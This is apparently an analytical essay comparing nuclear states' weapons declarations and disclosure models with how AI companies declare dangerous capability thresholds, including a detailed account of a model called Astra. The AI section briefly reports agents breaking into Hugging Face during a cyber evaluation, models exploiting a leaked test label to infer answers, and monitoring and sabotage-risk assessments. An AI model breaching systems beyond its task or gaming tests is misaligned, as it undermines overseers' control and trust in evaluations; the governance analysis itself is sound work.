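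On 7 December 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq gave the UN nearly 12,000 pages declaring that it had no weapons of mass destruction. This was largely true. Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme or kept its old stockpiles, although inspectors found missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, and American investigators later concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of his programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq could not prove its claim because it had destroyed so much in secret in 1991, and the United States called the declaration another deception.

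The invasion of March 2003 is a poor measure of how much Iraq suffered for its earlier lies. Pauly argues that nothing Saddam did would have prevented it, and cites President Bush saying privately that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. But Iraq's record of false declarations made the case for war much easier to believe.

### Libya and South Korea

Libya had been hiding nuclear work from the IAEA for about twenty years when it announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes. Kelley attributes the decision to the invasion of Iraq, although Libyan officials approached British intelligence a few days before the invasion began. In October, the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. By then Libya's leaders must have known that Western intelligence had penetrated their supply chain, and the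 programme was failing in any case.

Libya's disclosure went beyond what other governments knew. Western agencies had followed its dealings with Khan closely, but Kelley says they were surprised to learn that it had received drawings and instructions for a bomb. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council for information only. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year. But it did not give Libya the trust that South Africa had enjoyed, and removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from the country.

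South Korea's omissions were much smaller. In August 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. It also acknowledged that researchers separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. The government said it had not authorised the work. South Korea had recently brought the Additional Protocol into force, which made discovery more likely. The IAEA had already found traces of plutonium in samples and had been asking about laser research.

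The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. The tiny quantities justified some leniency, though an adversary of the United States that had secretly enriched uranium to 77 per cent would probably have been treated more harshly.

### Which declarations were honest

| Declaration | What was true | How outsiders learned | Time taken | Cost to the state |
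|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991: enriched uranium, no mention of weapons | It had built and dismantled six devices | The president's admission | 17 months | Almost none |
| North Korea, 1992: about 100 g of plutonium | It had separated more; the amount is unknown | Samples, then satellite photographs | Months, but never fully resolved | A crisis, followed by an offer of reactors |
| Iraq, 1991–95: mostly what inspectors already knew | It had run larger nuclear and biological programmes | Inspections, then Kamel's defection | Up to 4 years | Longer sanctions and lasting distrust |
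| Iraq, 2002: no banned weapons | Largely as declared | An American search after the invasion | About 2 years | Disbelief before a war that may have come anyway |
| Libya, before 2003: civilian work only | It had centrifuges and bomb drawings | Intelligence, then its own admission | About 20 years | Loss of the programme, but relief from sanctions |
| South Korea, before 2004: no enrichment or plutonium separation | It had done small experiments | Its own disclosure, after IAEA questions | 4 and 22 years | A reprimand |

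These cases cannot show how often states lie, because the table leaves out any government that has hidden a programme successfully. Iraq would have been missing in July 1990, when the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared sites and had reported no violation. Historians who have studied the programme think Iraq would probably have built a bomb in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The table also leaves out the many states with little nuclear material and nothing to hide, whose accurate reports attract no attention.

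In this small group, the states that made honest declarations had given up their programmes or decided to. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, Libya had decided to abandon its effort and South Korea's experiments were over. North Korea was building two larger reactors when it filed its false report. Ending a programme did not guarantee honesty, since Iraq kept concealing its past for about four years after destroying its weapons.

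South Africa changed course because a new leader replaced a president who had been determined to keep the bombs. Libya changed its strategy under the same ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, so a change of government was not essential. Both leaderships wanted to end their countries' isolation, and a secret that inspectors might discover later was an obstacle to that.

States were also more truthful when they expected to be caught, though they often disclosed only part of the truth. South Africa admitted to the uranium because it could not clean the plant well enough to hide it, but stayed silent about the bombs because it thought it could conceal them. North Korea seems to have made the same calculation but underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from a smear sample.

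Inspectors could also accept an honest declaration more easily when evidence survived. South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons and records before inspectors could see them, but South Africa still had the uranium from its bombs, which the IAEA could measure and compare with the enrichment plant's output. Iraq had destroyed biological agents without keeping adequate proof. South Africa's openness after 1993 and the goodwill that came with the end of apartheid also helped.

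The penalty is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because a government has to guess it in advance. South Africa expected to be treated like Iraq but was not. Libya was treated well for seven years, until NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011. NATO intervened in response to his attacks on an uprising, not his old nuclear programme, but North Korea's foreign ministry said that persuading Libya to disarm had been a way of preparing to invade it.

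## When it pays a state to tell the truth

A government deciding whether to declare a secret programme has to guess what will happen if it does, and what will happen if it stays quiet and is found out. Economists and political scientists have modelled parts of this decision. The simplest version needs five quantities.

### The declare-or-hide condition

Let D be the benefits of declaring, such as trade or the end of sanctions, and C the penalties that the admission itself brings. Declaring is then worth D − C. Let H be the value of what concealment preserves, such as a half-built bomb, p the chance that outsiders discover the secret, and F the full cost if they do, including the loss of the programme. Hiding is worth H − pF. A government that cares only about these consequences will declare if

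D − C ≥ H − pF, or equivalently p ≥ (H + C − D) / F.

Suppose that D = 3, C = 5, H = 1 and F = 10, where only the relative sizes matter. Declaring is then worth −2, and hiding is worth less only if p is above 0.3. If C rises to 8, declaring is worth −5, and p must be above 0.6 for declaring to be better than hiding.

So a harsher penalty for having a programme can make governments less honest about it. The penalty would also fall on a government that hid its programme and was caught, so F should rise as well. If C and F both rise by 3, p must reach 6/13, or about 0.46, which is lower than 0.6 but still well above 0.3. Whenever some chance of discovery would make a government honest, a penalty that falls equally on those who confess and those who get caught raises the chance required. A penalty for concealment alone lowers it. With C back at 5, doubling F to 20 reduces the required p from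 0.3 to 0.15. A better reward for declaring also lowers the required p. With F back at 10, raising D from 3 to 5 reduces it to 0.1.

Whether a state is better off declaring its programme depends on how far ahead its government looks. If outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret each year, they have a 23 per cent chance of discovering it within five years and a 64 per cent chance within twenty. With the first set of numbers, a leader who expects to leave office in five years would hide the programme, while one who cared about the next twenty would declare it.

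A government can also apply the condition to each secret separately, as South Africa did when it declared its uranium and kept quiet about its bombs. But the five quantities depend partly on what outsiders believe, so concealment preserves very little if outsiders treat silence as an admission of guilt.

### How silence can give a state away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out how far that suspicion can go. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) includes a model in which a salesman can reveal or withhold facts about a product, and buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

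Suppose each state's nuclear records deserve a score from 0 (a finished secret bomb) to 1 (completely clean), and scores are spread evenly over that range. Every state can prove its score without effort or risk, none can forge one, and everyone knows this. If all of them stay silent, their neighbours will assume the average, 0.5. States that score above 0.5 would look better if they published, so they do. The remaining silent states average 0.25, which gives those between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish too. The average then falls to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only a state with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unraveling.

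If governments behaved like this, an arms control agreement would hardly need to compel states to report. It would only have to make sure they had proof to show. Japan regularly publishes more about its plutonium than the guidelines require, which fits the theory fairly well.

Many states still stay silent, partly because their audiences disagree about what counts as good news. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) consider someone who does not know what the audience would like to hear. A state can face an acute form of this problem when it has two possible enemies, as in the model in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*. One enemy is inclined to attack if the country is weak, and the other is inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Showing that it is weak would reassure the second enemy but tempt the first to attack. The country may do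 best to keep both uncertain, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is.

Even those with the best record may stay silent. Bond and Zeng cite a study which found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while somewhat lower-rated restaurants displayed theirs to stand out from restaurants rated lower still.

### When a state may have no proof

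Unraveling also requires everyone to know that the state has the proof. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that company managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business, such as earnings forecasts, because investors cannot be sure the managers have any information to release. Investors therefore cannot distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

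Suppose that half of all states have no evidence about their own record, and that the other half have a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, as before. States with evidence will publish if they score above some level t and stay silent below it. The silent states are then a mixture. Half of all states are silent because they have no evidence, and their average score is 1/2. Another t/2 of all states are silent because their evidence is bad, and their average score is t/2. The average among all silent states is

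(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t).

A state that scores exactly t must do equally well by publishing, which earns it t, and by staying silent, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. States with evidence below that level stay silent, and their neighbours cannot change this even if they understand the situation perfectly.

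The same calculation works for any share u of states without evidence, and gives t = √u / (1 + √u).

| States without evidence | Score below which informed states stay silent | Silent states, as a share of all | Silent states that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A neighbour who treated every silent state as a cheat would be wrong about seven times in ten in the first row and nearly always right in the last. Requiring every state to keep good records therefore makes concealment harder even before an inspector reads them, because a state can no longer excuse its silence by saying it has no records.

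States partly choose whether to have evidence. A government that expects a score below 0.41 gains nothing from collecting proof it would never publish, and if the records might leak, it is safer without them. Iraq destroyed its records and suffered for it in 2002, when it could not prove that it had disarmed.

### Ambiguity in place of a weapon

In these disclosure models, the facts about the sender are fixed, and it chooses only whether to reveal them. But a state can change the facts by building a weapon, and it may be more likely to build one if it knows others will see whether it has. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use this point to argue that ambiguity can reduce arming.

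Their model has a small state, which starts without advanced weapons, and a big power that may attack it. The small state decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. Inspections cost almost nothing and always show correctly whether the state has weapons. The big power's leader may be a hawk, who would attack whether or not the small state was armed, a dove, who would never attack, or an opportunist, who would attack only an unarmed state. The small state doesn't know which it faces. The big power doesn't know whether the small state's leader is normal or "crazy", meaning liable to do something like share the weapons with terrorists, and inspections can't reveal this.

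To illustrate the argument, suppose the big power's leader has a 20 per cent chance of being a hawk, a 50 per cent chance of being an opportunist and a 30 per cent chance of being a dove. The small state would lose 10 in an attack if it was unarmed and 5 if it was armed. The programme costs 2 and has an 80 per cent chance of success.

With full disclosure, an unarmed state faces a 70 per cent chance of attack and an expected loss of 7. An armed state faces attack only from the hawk, so its expected loss is 20 per cent of 5, which is 1. A successful programme therefore reduces the expected loss by 6, and an 80 per cent chance of success makes the programme worth 4.8. That is far more than it costs, so the state arms.

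With full ambiguity, the big power cannot tell whether the state is armed, so having a weapon does not change the chance of attack. It only limits the damage. Let k be the cost of the programme, s its chance of success, g the amount by which a weapon reduces the loss from an attack, and a the chance of attack. Arming pays only if

s × a × g > k.

Here that means 0.8 × a × 5 > 2, so a must be above 0.5. The state cannot safely stop arming altogether, because opportunists would realise this and attack. In the model's equilibrium, the chance of attack is exactly 50 per cent. A crazy leader still arms every time, while a normal leader arms only often enough to deter some opportunists.

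In the model, an armed state does not spoil this arrangement by inviting the inspectors in, because the big power would conclude that the state's leader was crazy. That inference is reasonable, since showing a weapon helps only if it prevents an attack and lets the state keep the weapon, and a crazy leader values that outcome most. Even some doves would attack a state they believed to be both armed and crazy. If the big power feared such leaders less, the armed state would show its weapon and unraveling would return.

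Whether the big power benefits from tolerating ambiguity depends on the cost of the weapon. If the weapon is so expensive that the small state would not build one even under inspection, the big power loses by tolerating ambiguity. If it is so cheap that the small state will almost certainly build one anyway, an opportunistic big-power leader would rather know whether it has. At costs between these extremes, every kind of big-power leader can be better off not knowing.

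The small state may be worse off under ambiguity, though, because some opportunists will attack it when it is armed, thinking it is not. In the numerical example the overall chance of attack is 30 per cent with disclosure and 50 per cent with ambiguity, so war can be more likely even when there are fewer weapons. For the same numbers, the model also has one equilibrium with full disclosure and another with full ambiguity, and it cannot be used to predict which one real governments would reach.

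Some officials have reasoned this way. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice foreign minister who asked visiting American scientists not to report that his country had the bomb, since "this may cause the U.S. to act against us". They also cite a study reporting that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no banned weapons but refused to remove all doubt for fear of encouraging his enemies. The Iraqi evidence is harder to weigh, because Pauly found no new support for a deliberate bluff.

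Real weapons programmes also pass through stages. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a state may be most vulnerable to attack when it has completed some steps and not others, but their model has no stages between unarmed and armed. It is therefore of little use for explaining the case of Iran in 2025, whose enemies knew roughly which steps it had finished.

### What else inspectors would learn

A state that has no weapons and no wish to bluff may still refuse inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a conflict between two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the agreement.

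Suppose it takes at least an 80 per cent chance of detection to deter the inspected state from cheating, but any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating would also show an enemy where to strike. No level of inspection satisfies both governments, so they make no deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors learned nothing else of military use, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

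In the declare-or-hide condition, this exposure adds to C if declaring brings in inspectors whom the state could otherwise keep out. With the first set of numbers, adding 4 for exposure raises the required p from 0.3 to 0.7. This applies even to a government that expects no punishment for what it declares.

Iraq is the main example. The Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to examine the office and the presidential palaces, and what they saw there would have been very useful to anyone planning a coup. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Recordings captured after the invasion show Saddam and his officials discussing this risk in meetings. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like the office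 and the palaces.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which is the inference that follows from the unraveling argument. They were wrong because the refusal had another motive, a possibility that some intelligence analysts raised at the time.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that, without this conflict, the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons and the war would not have happened. This is less convincing, because their evidence that inspections could have been thorough enough comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after an American army had removed its government. And if Pauly is right that nothing Saddam did would have prevented the invasion, better inspections would not have either.

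Evidence from the interwar years shows that a government may want to hide weakness. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because states could quickly mobilize conscripts and civilian aircraft. Britain objected to such inspections. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried in 1933 about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard", and officials thought that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it if the French learned how weak Britain's forces were.

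Careful design can sometimes ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but dropped the proposal when it realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

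### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

Whether such a solution exists depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assessed 24 weapons technologies on two features. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would see beyond what the agreement covers.

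| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements faced few obstacles | Warships: agreements relied on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military version hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: no agreements |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are very hard to tell apart. But the technology has few uses, and governments usually keep it separate from everything else, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not raise any wider military danger. They even saw an advantage in inspection, because Moscow would have less reason to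 attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose weapons are hard to distinguish from peaceful equipment. Anti-satellite weapons entered it in the 1970s, as satellites spread through the economy and the armed forces. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle settle such questions but would disclose too much. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has never had a reliable way to check compliance.

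The pattern is persuasive, but it rests on few cases. Only two technologies fell in the easiest group and five in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe had to use their own judgment to classify them. Other explanations also fit some of the events. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe stress that military missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets on their launch pads, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes would have made missiles easier to count, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

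### Secrets that the discoverer also keeps

The chance of discovery, p, may overstate the risk to a government that hides a programme, because it incurs the penalty F only if whoever discovers the programme is prepared to act. If r is the chance that they are, the expected penalty for hiding is prF. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has an even chance of finding a state's programme, and the agency's government would expose only half of what it found. The chance of incurring the penalty is then 25 per cent. That is below the 30 per cent needed in the first example, so the state keeps its programme secret even though p is 0.5.

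A government that discovers a violation often has good reason to keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. Publishing the intelligence helps to get the violator punished, but it also shows the violator and everyone else how to avoid detection next time. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to send people back to destroy the evidence. The American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba were a diplomatic triumph in 1962, but a CIA memorandum the following March complained that the Soviets would know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". A government can leave out the sensitive details, but its accusation is then much easier to deny.

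Carnegie and Carson apply this to Pakistan. In 1978 American officials had clear indications that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They knew that publicity would help other countries stop and punish it, but they kept quiet. The need to protect sources can explain that decision, but it is a weaker explanation for their silence in the 1980s, when the United States also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

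Exposing a violation may also weaken the rules that were broken. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that when a violation is publicised, other states conclude that cheating is more common than they thought and see the violator as more threatening. A government that wants to preserve the NPT may therefore expose only some of the violations it knows about. For a state considering concealment, r then depends heavily on who is likely to discover the secret and what they want from it.

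One remedy is to give the intelligence to an international body that can keep it confidential, check it and announce only a conclusion. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled data on intelligence disclosures and known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The second finding is somewhat uncertain because nobody can count the facilities that are still hidden.

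Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers shared intelligence critical to verification, despite the risks for the agencies that provide it and the inspectors who use it. A government can pass on what it knows about its enemies and withhold what it knows about its friends. The accused state may also be unable to examine the evidence and can then more easily dismiss it as a forgery, as Iran has done.

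### Governments that do not know what they have

These models mostly treat a state as a single person who knows what the state possesses, which is probably their least realistic assumption. If Saddam had to tell his inner circle that Iraq had no banned weapons, some of the most senior people in the country must have been unsure. South Korea's government said it had not authorised its scientists' experiments. Even a leader who knows about a weapon may not know whether it works, as was apparently the case in Pakistan before 1998.

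A leader may be better off declaring when the official who runs the programme is better off hiding the truth. Suppose the first set of numbers applies to the leader, who is then better off declaring if p is at least 0.3, and the actual chance of discovery is 0.45. The leader would choose to declare. But the official may have more to fear from an admission, such as losing a job or going to prison for earlier lies. If C is 8 for the official and the other quantities are the same, p would have to reach 0.6 before the official was better off telling the leader the truth. The official would therefore say nothing, and the leader would sign a false declaration, believing it to be true.

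Bad news may also have to pass through several people. If each of five officials passes it on nine times in ten, it reaches the leader only 59 per cent of the time.

Officials' own interests can block an agreement as well as corrupt a declaration. The Soviet armed forces had long resisted inspections, arguing that they would expose military secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, by the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the political leaders had decided that the officers were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. They concluded that inspections would embarrass the military without weakening the country, and accepted them even though Soviet security had not changed much.

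Some newer research gives more weight to domestic politics. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book arguing that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. South Africa's disarmament under de Klerk fits the idea that domestic change matters, although it did not depend on an agreement with an adversary.

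Other governments then have to decide how to treat a false declaration that may have been an honest mistake. If they punish mistakes as severely as lies, leaders have a strong reason to find out what their own laboratories are doing, but an official who discovers an old error has an equally strong reason to hide it. Forgiving mistakes makes them easier to report, but it also allows a government that lied to claim that it didn't know.

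## How AI capability levels are declared today

Nearly all public declarations that an AI system has reached a dangerous level of capability come from the company that built it. That company usually defines the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed it, and chooses the safeguards that follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework explaining how they do this. Governments have begun to require some reporting, but mostly about things that are easier to check than capabilities.

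### Three companies' thresholds

The simplest framework is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version has two levels. It defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends the safeguards.

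Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a warning stage. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and some lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. For each critical level, the company also sets an alert threshold that a model is meant to reach first. When a model reaches the threshold, the company has to work out how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response, which may include moving the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from that level. Reporting whether a model has reached the alert threshold is more informative than reporting only that it has not reached the critical level. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not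 the critical level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- AI that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI that an organisation relies on so heavily that the system could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term this mostly means AI used inside AI companies.
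- AI that can do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

Making researchers twice as productive would probably not double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase.

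Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. It therefore relies on written arguments, which it publishes in a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it promises to publish an extra analysis within 30 days. Because the 30 days start at that determination, a slow decision could delay publication. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. At least 200 employees receive it without redactions, which makes it harder for the company to publish claims that many staff know to be false.

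### How OpenAI declared Astra Critical

The most serious declaration so far concerns Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

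Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the models it watches. The declaration was one reason for tighter controls. Another was that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident and held back a large training run until 28 August.

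On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Its evidence came from three kinds of test, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in more detail.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead.

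OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

Finally, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a particular file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

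This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But the definition doesn't say how many critical systems count as "many", so OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra's success against a browser and an operating system showed that it could do the same to enough of them. A developer that wanted to answer "not crossed" could have relied on that vagueness.

Two days after the declaration, OpenAI released Astra to the public. Its framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged that they did. It had trained Astra to refuse 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at first it limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. The public learned from one company, in one announcement, both that the model was dangerous and that the danger was under control.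 Outsiders had much better evidence for the first claim, because anyone can eventually check whether a reported software flaw is real.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August was a precautionary declaration, meaning that the company treated the threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first major declarations were also precautionary.

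| Date | Model | Ability | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Help with weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology | High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Not crossed, but hard to rule out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical cannot be ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical |
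| 3 September 2026 | Astra | Biology | High, as a precaution |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of protections in Anthropic's earlier policies. Anthropic activated it for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could rule this out for every earlier model, but not for Claude Opus 4. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

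OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High capability in biology. The next month it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, and treated it as having reached that level. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI still called its High rating for biology precautionary. Its tests of Astra show why a firm rating is difficult. OpenAI compares the model's scores with those of human experts, and reports two figures because Astra refuses to answer some dangerous questions.

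| Test | Expert threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology laboratory problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as right answers to get a cautious upper limit. Astra passed two of the thresholds and failed one whether refusals are counted as right or wrong. The result in the third row depends on how 16 refusals among 60 questions are counted. Astra answered about 86 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, which would also pass, though the questions it refused may have been harder.

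None of these tests shows whether a novice with Astra's help could do the laboratory work. OpenAI says further studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the four tests because models may now be scoring as high as the tests allow.

The tests for Critical capability in biology are newer, and their thresholds are largely a matter of opinion. OpenAI based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and says they were difficult to set. Astra fell short on all four tests. In one, where a model must predict how well variants of a virus shell will package, it scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI has retired an older test partly because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true", which let some versions of the model infer that only one of the five options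 was correct. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium is also partly a convention, but plutonium can be weighed, and a mislabelled file would not change the reading.

Precaution lets a company add safeguards before it has proof, when waiting could be dangerous. But a precautionary label can stay the same while the models improve. ChatGPT agent and Astra are both rated High in biology, although Astra is far more capable in general. A reader would have to look at the individual scores to see what had changed.

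In February 2026 Anthropic tried an alternative to a precautionary declaration. Its AI R&D-4 threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so the public got much of the analysis without Anthropic declaring the threshold crossed.

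### Moving the line

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone.

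Anthropic gives competition as the reason. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its research threshold if it lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Google DeepMind may also judge that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections. That may be true of each release on its own, but several companies reasoning this way could all release dangerous models.

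The threshold for automating research also moved. The old one was about replacing an entry-level researcher, while the new one requires either a model that could replace the entire research staff or a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. Less capable models still get some scrutiny, because the new sabotage threshold partly overlaps with the old research threshold. But "not crossed" means different things under the old and new policies, much as American sanctions on Pakistan depended at different times on enriching uranium, possessing a bomb and testing one.

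Anthropic's Risk Reports also describe risk in degrees. The second, published in August 2026, raised the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. A yes-or-no declaration would have hidden that change. The post also says that Anthropic revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Its earlier assurance had been wrong, apparently in good faith, and outsiders learned this because the company told them.

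Outside reviewers have started to check these reports. In May, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report. It published its original review and an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only in limited circumstances. One is when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Another is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, asks for one.

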